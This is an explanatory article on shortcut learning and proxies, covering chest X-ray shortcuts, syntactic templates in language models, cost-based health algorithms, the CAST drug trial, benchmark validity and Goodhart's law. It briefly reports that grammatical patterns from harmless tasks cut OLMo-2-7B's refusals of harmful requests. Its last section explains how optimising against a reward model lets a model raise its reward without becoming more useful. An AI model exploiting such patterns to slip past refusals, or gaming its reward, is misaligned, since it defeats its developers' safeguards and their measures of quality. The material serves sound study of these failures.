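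In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that rely on different features but score equally well on test data similar to the training data. These models can behave differently under distribution shift, and a developer cannot use the test scores to choose between them. An arbitrary factor, such as the random numbers used to start training, may determine which model the procedure produces.

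The outcome is not always arbitrary, though. In a comparison of 89 varied image models, the classes that suffered most from spurious features were largely the same across models. This suggests that the training data mattered more than how each model was trained, as simplicity bias would predict when one feature is clearly easier to learn than the others.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

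The best-documented shortcuts in medicine come from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

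A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two places combined, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it did better on the mixture than on either part.

A model can get a high AUC by recognising the hospital, because the AUC depends on how the model ranks random pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three quarters of such pairs in the mixture, the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignored the X-ray and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate, which had an AUC of 0.861.

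Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

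Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half from Mount Sinai, half from the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
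| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, the network performed about equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's score rose on the internal test and tended to fall in Indiana. A developer who chose the version with the highest internal test score would have picked the one that scored lowest of the five in Indiana.

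The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUCs there have margins of about 0.09 either way. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana, but with so few cases a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The hospitals also differed in ways besides their equipment. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labels counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility. The five-set experiment is stronger evidence than the raw comparisons because Zech and colleagues controlled the shortcut themselves.

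A model trained on data from one hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the images only when they inspected them by hand afterwards.

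Some shortcuts may even work in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It might do well in tests at any hospital with similar practices but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have just arrived and have not been treated yet. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the problem arises because the data describe patients after doctors have treated them.

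### COVID-19 and worst-case data collection

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model to find out what it relied on. They assembled their first dataset in the usual way, taking positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and pictures from websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

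The model did very well on new images from those sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Valencian data to be safer for training, because the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team had published both. But a model trained on the Valencian data had a similar drop when tested on images from the first sources. The Valencian negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period, so they apparently still differed enough from the positive images for the model to use those differences as a shortcut.

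DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Excess complexity was not the cause, since simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, did not generalise any better. The drop also remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check addressed the possibility that the published images showed obvious disease, whereas some Valencian patients had a positive test but normal lungs.

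Researchers tested one suspected shortcut by swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative chest X-ray. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.6 for the positive image and rose by 13.9 for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a far smaller effect. A rise of 13.9 multiplies the odds by about a million, even though the markers show nothing about the patient's lungs.

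Some of the maps of influential pixels highlighted the lungs, so the model did use them to some extent. But DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of its performance came from real signs of the disease. Half of its performance disappeared at new hospitals, and part of the rest probably came from shortcuts that the two datasets shared, such as how patients stood in front of the scanner. A good score at a new hospital is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

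*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes later work that found other shortcuts in data of this kind, using classifiers that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative images. In COVIDx, an early open collection, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast, which made it possible to predict the diagnosis from those features. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals did not have these shortcuts. Careful collection seems to have helped avoid them, although a detector for sharpness cannot rule out other shortcuts.

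Masking parts of an image is another way to check for shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* reports that it gives clear evidence of them in chest X-rays, but that performance under masking showed no sign of them in retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma. A network may use the wrong feature within the right region, which a map of influential regions cannot reveal.

Medical images contain information unrelated to the body part they show, and a model can use it to make predictions. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, and maps appeared to show which parts of the knee mattered. It more plausibly relied on traces of things that correlate with diet, such as the patient's background or the clinic that took the image, than on any effect of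 beans on the knee. If the network had been trained to predict a disease, people might have mistaken the same kind of result for a medical discovery.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Language models are trained on text that contains similar coincidences. Questions about geography may tend to follow different grammatical patterns from questions about films, so a model can learn to associate each pattern with a subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call these patterns syntactic templates, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their opening example, a model that has learned to answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

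To control the association between grammar and topic, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each topic its own grammatical pattern. To avoid revealing the topic in other ways, each sentence said only that two things were associated, without words like "located". The researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these sentences, then asked for the same facts using either the topic's usual pattern or another topic's. The table shows the share of correct completions for the smallest and largest models, which have 1 billion and 13 billion parameters.

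| Wording | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, different grammar | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by about half when a neutral sentence used another subject's pattern, which should not have happened if the models had simply memorised which names go together. With the usual pattern, replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models were giving the trained answer even when it no longer fit the sentence.

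When random words filled the same grammatical pattern, accuracy fell to between 0.13 and 0.24, so the sequence of parts of speech was not enough by itself. The models seem to have relied on the pattern together with reasonably normal wording, which makes "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" an extreme case rather than a typical one.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in models they had not trained for the purpose, using tasks from a public instruction dataset. On a tweet sentiment task with synonyms in the instruction, changing the pattern lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.48 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 in GPT-4o. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had seen the dataset. They did not test reasoning models.

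The way Shaib and colleagues classified patterns is another reason to read these drops cautiously. For each example, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if the model answered wrongly. A model that answers an instruction wrongly in its original wording will often answer wrongly with synonyms too, so some drop is likely in any model that is sensitive to phrasing. The synthetic experiment avoids this weakness because the researchers assigned the patterns themselves.

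The association can also affect safety training. Adding phrases with a pattern typical of harmless tasks made OLMo-2-7B refuse far fewer harmful requests in some conditions. However, patterns from mathematics problems often made it refuse more.

### Which of two features a classifier learns

Simplicity bias predicts that a model will learn the easier feature, but "easier" is hard to define in advance for text. A more recent experiment measured it by training a model on data where either of two features could predict the label. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose. The labels were just X and Y, so the model could have learned to tell code from prose or Spanish from English. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules give opposite answers, and found that it had learned to tell Spanish from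 English.

They repeated this with 37 features in 663 pairs. For features A and B, they measured how far the model's log-odds leaned towards A in the two test groups where A and B disagreed. A single number for each feature, its strength, described most of the results:

lean towards A over B ≈ strength(A) − strength(B).

The difference in strength between two features predicts which one wins, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs correctly predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92.4% of the time. The strongest features included the language of a passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, both of which change the text throughout. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. In one case, the model had to choose between emotional tone and lying, and it classified a passage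 of flat, absurd falsehoods about ocean tides as "not emotional".

The pattern has a simple explanation for linear probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Suppose feature A shifts the average activation by a vector +a or −a, and feature B shifts it by +b or −b. If the training classes are (+a, +b) and (−a, −b), a simple probe points in the direction a + b. A test passage with +a and −b then gets the score

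(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe relies more on whichever feature shifts the activations more. A feature's influence grows with the square of the shift, as in the two-weight model, where a shortcut three times as large had nine times the influence. Measured strengths for probes closely tracked the size of the shift. The relationship was much looser for fine-tuning, and the researchers could not find out why.

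A single number for each feature can't fully explain which feature a model learns. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hesitant, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned to separate them by mood. When the confident passages were sad and the hesitant ones happy, it learned to use confidence instead. If two features were nearly equal in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, which is a small instance of underspecification.

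An automated research system did much of this work under human direction. The person who wrote it up thought the overall story was about 80% likely to be right, but that at least one of the conclusions was probably wrong. The training data were also an extreme case, because the two features coincided in every example.

### Whether scale and pretraining remove the problem

Most of the medical cases involve networks that are small by current standards, and larger models trained on far more data may rely less on shortcuts. A bigger dataset is more likely to include exceptions such as cows on beaches, and pretraining on varied material could make the intended feature as easy to extract as the shortcut.

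The experiments that pitted text features against each other give the first idea some support. When the researchers added examples in which the two features disagreed, the number of such examples mattered, not their share of the data. If that holds generally, a dataset a hundred times larger with the same rate of exceptions should do more to correct a shortcut. But the extra data would not help if the coincidence had no exceptions, as when all the positive images for a disease come from one source. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning in radiology, and Geirhos and colleagues made the same point earlier about large image collections.

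Pretraining did not stop the X-ray models from learning shortcuts. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Chest X-ray models with broader training have also shown signs of shortcut learning. *RoentMod* tested existing models that detect multiple diseases, including foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for use in many tasks. It used a generative model to add one disease to a normal X-ray and found that the predicted probability of other diseases rose too. The models may have learned that diseases tend to occur together. But some diseases look alike, and the edit may have added traces of more than one.

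In the synthetic experiment by Shaib and colleagues, increasing language models from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters did not reduce their reliance on shortcuts. The largest model scored 0.84 on paraphrases within the usual subject, against 0.53 for the smallest. But with another subject's pattern and the original wording, it scored 0.40, slightly below the smallest model's 0.42. Instruction-trained versions relied on the patterns as much as versions without that training. The surname experiment, which used smaller models, is consistent with these results.

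The results on feature strength are more mixed. Rankings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model carried over fairly well to a 32-billion-parameter model, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for fine-tuning. All the safety-related features were stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model than in the small one. Harmful advice gained the most, while the others mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking. The 27-billion-parameter model also responded well when the prompt named the feature to use, even for lying, which suggests that it could already detect the weaker feature but needed a cue to favor it.

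The models trained in these experiments were all far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results don't rule out an improvement at that scale. The experiments found a gain in models' ability to extract the intended feature, but a much less consistent gain in their tendency to rely on it when something easier predicts the label equally well.

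## Predicting a stand-in for the quantity that matters

A model that avoids every shortcut can still mislead its users if its training label measures something other than the goal. A hospital may want to know which patients are sickest, but its records contain bills, diagnoses and test results. Any of these can serve as a proxy for illness, and a model may learn to predict the proxy perfectly.

### What accuracy and calibration leave out

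Write the recorded label Y as the goal G plus a discrepancy D:

Y = G + D.

Suppose Y is a patient's medical costs next year, and G is what those costs would be if everyone with the same illness received the same care. For a patient who has trouble getting to a clinic, D is negative. A model trained to minimise squared error approaches the average label among cases with the same features X:

f(X) = E[Y | X] = E[G | X] + E[D | X].

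Unless D averages zero for every combination of features, the model learns the discrepancy along with the goal, however much data it has.

Accuracy and calibration both compare the model's output with Y, and neither involves G. You could change every value of G and adjust D to keep the sum the same, and the model would get exactly the same test results. For a model that is calibrated within group a,

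E[G | f(X) = r, group a] = r − E[D | f(X) = r, group a].

Two groups with the same score can therefore differ in the goal, G, by as much as they differ in the average discrepancy. Finding this difference requires measuring G by some means other than the label.

A model's strongest predictors sometimes suggest that it is predicting a stand-in. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes an earlier study of which items in medical records best predicted a stroke. The strongest included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which make no sense as risk factors. The label was a billing code, which patients receive only if they see a doctor and get the right tests, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

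### Health costs in place of health needs

A well-known example of a misleading label comes from American care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for these programmes. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race as an input.

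The researchers had the scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm treated Black and White patients almost equally when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor with only the cost data would have had little reason to object.

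Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The laboratory results matter because they do not depend on how doctors record diagnoses.

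The discrepancy was in the costs, which averaged $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Their data do not show how much each one contributes.

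To estimate how the gap affected admission to the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. In practice, doctors' judgement corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

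### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
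| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

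Some of that improvement came from overlap between the new label, which included health, and the measure of success, which was a count of illnesses. Diagnoses are also only a proxy for health needs. If people who rarely see a doctor have more undiagnosed illness, a count of diagnoses will understate their needs.

Relabelling did not address a second proxy, the use of need to stand in for benefit. The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding them requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. A better measure of need helps if that assumption is true, but does not test it.

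### A treatment that improved the marker and increased deaths

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they choose what to measure in a trial. A trial can be smaller and shorter if it measures a surrogate endpoint, which is a marker, such as tumour growth, used in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival. Doctors who rely on a surrogate endpoint give treatments to change it, whereas the hospital in the previous example used its proxy only to select patients.

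Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also save lives in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried one or more of three drugs. The drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared only people whose marker had already responded to treatment.

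The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. In the final count, after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
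| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused nearly five extra deaths per hundred patients. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that drug companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this danger. Some patients die after a heart attack even without the drugs, so an increase in deaths is hard to recognise without a comparable group of untreated patients. A follow-on trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess cardiac deaths, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes.

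### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves a marker and improving the marker improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper shows that a marker can satisfy several earlier definitions of a good surrogate and still produce the paradox. Other researchers also use the term when the marker and the outcome are only correlated, as in CAST.

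Three sets of causal paths could connect the heart drugs with survival:

- drug → fewer extra beats → survival
- drug → survival, by a route that bypasses the extra beats
- heart damage → extra beats, and heart damage → survival

A doctor who relies on extra heartbeats as a marker assumes that suppressing them with a drug prevents deaths. The drug may also cause harm in another way, and that harm may outweigh the benefit. Heart damage is a confounder because it can cause both the extra beats and death, so the beats can predict death even if suppressing them does nothing. Randomising the drug does not remove this confounding, because the beats themselves are not randomly assigned.

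The paths can be combined in a formula. Let u describe a type of patient, including everything that influences both the marker and survival. Let p₁(u) and p₀(u) be the probabilities of a good marker with and without the drug, and let b(u) be the change in survival that a good marker brings without the drug. Then

effect on survival(u) = d(u) + [p₁(u) − p₀(u)] × b(u),

where d(u) is the drug's direct effect, averaged over the marker values of treated patients. The overall effect is the average of this expression across patients.

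*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three sources of the paradox. The drug may directly worsen the outcome, the relationship between the marker and the outcome may be confounded, or the drug may improve the marker in different patients from those who benefit from a better marker.

The third can occur even with no direct effect and no confounding. Suppose half the patients are type A and half are type B. In type A, the drug raises the probability of a good marker by 60 percentage points, but a good marker lowers survival by 10 points. In type B, the drug lowers the probability of a good marker by 20 points, and a good marker raises survival by 40 points. On average, the drug raises the probability of a good marker by 20 points, and a good marker raises survival by 15 points. But the drug lowers survival by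 6 points in type A and 8 in type B, an average of 7.

The formula also shows what would exclude the paradox. For every type of patient, the drug must not make the marker worse, a better marker must not reduce survival, and the drug must not do harm by another route. No term can then be negative. If the marker has many levels, the first condition becomes

P(S > s | drug, u) ≥ P(S > s | no drug, u) for every level s,

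where higher values of the marker S are better. Chen and colleagues study conditions for markers that carry the whole effect of the treatment. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, extends such results to treatments that also have a direct effect.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a drug with a small direct harm may still save lives overall. They are also hard to check, because u may include things that nobody measured. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes alternative conditions that involve only observed data and can therefore be tested.

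An influential test, proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989, checks whether adjusting for the marker removes the association between treatment and outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The test can also mislead if both the drug and heart damage influence the marker, because it then adjusts for a collider.

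Nobody has established how the drugs in CAST killed patients. The extra deaths from arrhythmia suggest that the drugs directly provoked fatal irregular beats while suppressing minor ones. Patients entered the randomised comparison only after a drug had suppressed their minor irregular beats, which makes the third explanation less likely.

### Whether AI benchmarks measure what they are named for

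A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score is usually a proxy for an ability such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about that ability. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems, and a model gets credit if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

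In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

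Bean and colleagues describe several ways a benchmark score can depend on something other than the ability it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, so a model could reason correctly and still lose marks for formatting. Others reused exams designed for people. AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

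The review mostly shows what benchmark developers reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its article never discusses validity, and the evidence an article does give can be weak. The reviewers' judgements also varied. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Psychologists check a test by comparing it with others. They look for convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same ability correlate, and discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different abilities correlate less. Model size confounds the same check on language model benchmarks, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Two mathematics benchmarks may correlate because both measure mathematical ability, or merely because larger models do better on both.

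*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined this problem using results from a public leaderboard of open models. Standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for model size. Kearns built an alternative in which size influences abilities, which then influence scores, with some measurement error. Given its number of parameters, the alternative fitted the data better than factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. Better prediction makes the extracted abilities more credible, but the names people give them still need independent evidence.

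### Questioning a proxy before use

A second measure of the goal is most useful if its errors have different causes. If the label is Y = G + D and the second measure is M = G + D′, subtracting one from the other gives D − D′, so any error they share cancels out. Health costs and recorded diagnoses both depend on seeing a doctor, so they could agree closely while missing the same patients. A survey of a random sample of people, including those who never visit a clinic, would be a better check. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining several metrics with qualitative accounts and involving the people affected, who may know about errors that all the metrics share.

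The second measure should then be compared with the score separately for each group, because the overall correlation can be high even if the proxy understates the needs of a minority. Removing race from the health-cost algorithm's inputs did not prevent this, and the researchers needed patients' recorded race to discover it. The comparison will miss a discrepancy related to an unrecorded characteristic, such as how far patients live from a clinic.

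If people will act to change the proxy, they also need evidence that past interventions on it changed the goal. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes this from evidence that a marker predicts how individual patients will do. Across trials of treatment after surgery for colon cancer, effects on survival without a recurrence predicted effects on overall survival well. In most advanced solid tumours, neither tumour shrinkage nor the time before the cancer progressed was an acceptable surrogate for overall survival.

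Researchers can use earlier trials to estimate the risk that a new treatment will improve the marker but harm patients. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a method that treats the effects on the marker and the outcome as jointly normal across trials. Suppose the outcome effects have mean β and standard deviation τ, and their correlation with the marker effects is ρ. If a new treatment has an average effect on the marker, the probability that it harms the outcome is

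Φ(−β / (τ√(1 − ρ²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.9 but a mean benefit of only 0.2 standard deviations, the probability of harm is 32%. With a correlation of 0.3 and a mean benefit of 2 standard deviations, it is about 2%. A high correlation alone therefore does not make a surrogate safe.

This calculation assumes that the new treatment resembles those in the earlier trials. A drug that works in a new way may affect survival by a route that none of the earlier drugs used, and the estimated risk would not include that effect. Benchmarks have the same limitation. Past improvements in a score may have come with better performance on real work, but that relationship may not hold for a new training method that raises the score in a different way.

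## What optimisation does to a proxy

A proxy can also stop working because people start using it as a target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to Keith Hoskin.

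The law does not explain why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors.
- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches cases unlike the ones in which the proxy tracked the goal.
- **Causal:** an action changes the proxy without changing whatever connected it to the goal.
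- **Adversarial:** somebody with other aims exploits the proxy.

Choosing among existing options is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure requires an intervention.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a proxy M equals the goal G plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If G has mean μ and the noise averages zero, then

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

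The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the goal. A high score therefore predicts a high value of the goal, but a less extreme one.

Say a developer generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of true quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5 on average. Half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so the winner's true quality averages half its score, or about 1.8. Selecting on true quality directly would have given an answer with an average quality of 2.5.

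With 10,000 answers, the winner's score rises to about 5.4 and its quality to about 2.7. The gap between them grows from 1.8 to 2.7, but the extra selection still improves quality. Under these assumptions, expected quality always rises with the score, so regressional error can make quality gains smaller than score gains but can't make optimisation harmful.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. If every answer's score is equally noisy, the correction only lowers the expected quality and leaves the ranking unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, it can change which answer is chosen. With the same distribution of quality, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 3 implies an expected quality of 0.75, while a score of 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 implies 1.6. The developer needs to know the variances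 to make this correction, and no correction recovers the quality lost by choosing with an inexact measure.

### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring result about extra selection depends on the noise being normally distributed. Suppose half the candidates are good (G = 1), half are bad (G = 0), and a candidate passes if its score exceeds a threshold. The table gives the share of passing candidates that are good, for three kinds of noise.

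| Threshold | Normal noise (standard deviation 1) | Exponential noise (mean 1) | Power-law noise (exceeds x with probability x^−2.5, for x ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To pass the threshold, a good candidate needs an error one point smaller than a bad candidate needs. With normal noise, large errors become rare so quickly that this advantage matters more as the threshold rises. With exponential noise, the advantage multiplies the chance of passing by the same factor at every threshold. With power-law noise, an error of 100 is only slightly rarer than an error of 99, so the advantage almost disappears at high thresholds. Nearly everyone who passes then has an enormous error, and good candidates are about as likely as bad ones to have it.

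El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection neither helps nor harms. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, the expected goal rises and then falls back to the average for unselected candidates, which is a strong Goodhart's law. The tail of the goal's distribution also matters, because selecting for the highest scores works very well if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error.

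A high overall correlation between proxy and goal gives limited protection when selection is strict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for thick-tailed errors, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal among all candidates. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 requires keeping at least the top 48% of candidates, and 0.99 requires keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

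These calculations assume that the errors are independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that strong selection can make the expected goal arbitrarily bad if the worst options also have the most extreme errors. They illustrate a related danger with a simulated recommendation system, whose measure underestimates how quickly users get addicted to what they see. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal. They present this as a suggestive example, not evidence about real platforms.

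### Staying close to the original model

Language-model developers commonly use a proxy called a reward model, which scores answers and is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

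KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and original models produce the answer x.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model's answers exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t³. If training raises the share of answers with rewards above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10¹³), or 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for keeping the better of two answers. The other 99,999 answers in every 100,000 are no better than before, so the trained model can earn a much higher reward and stay very close to the original without being more useful.

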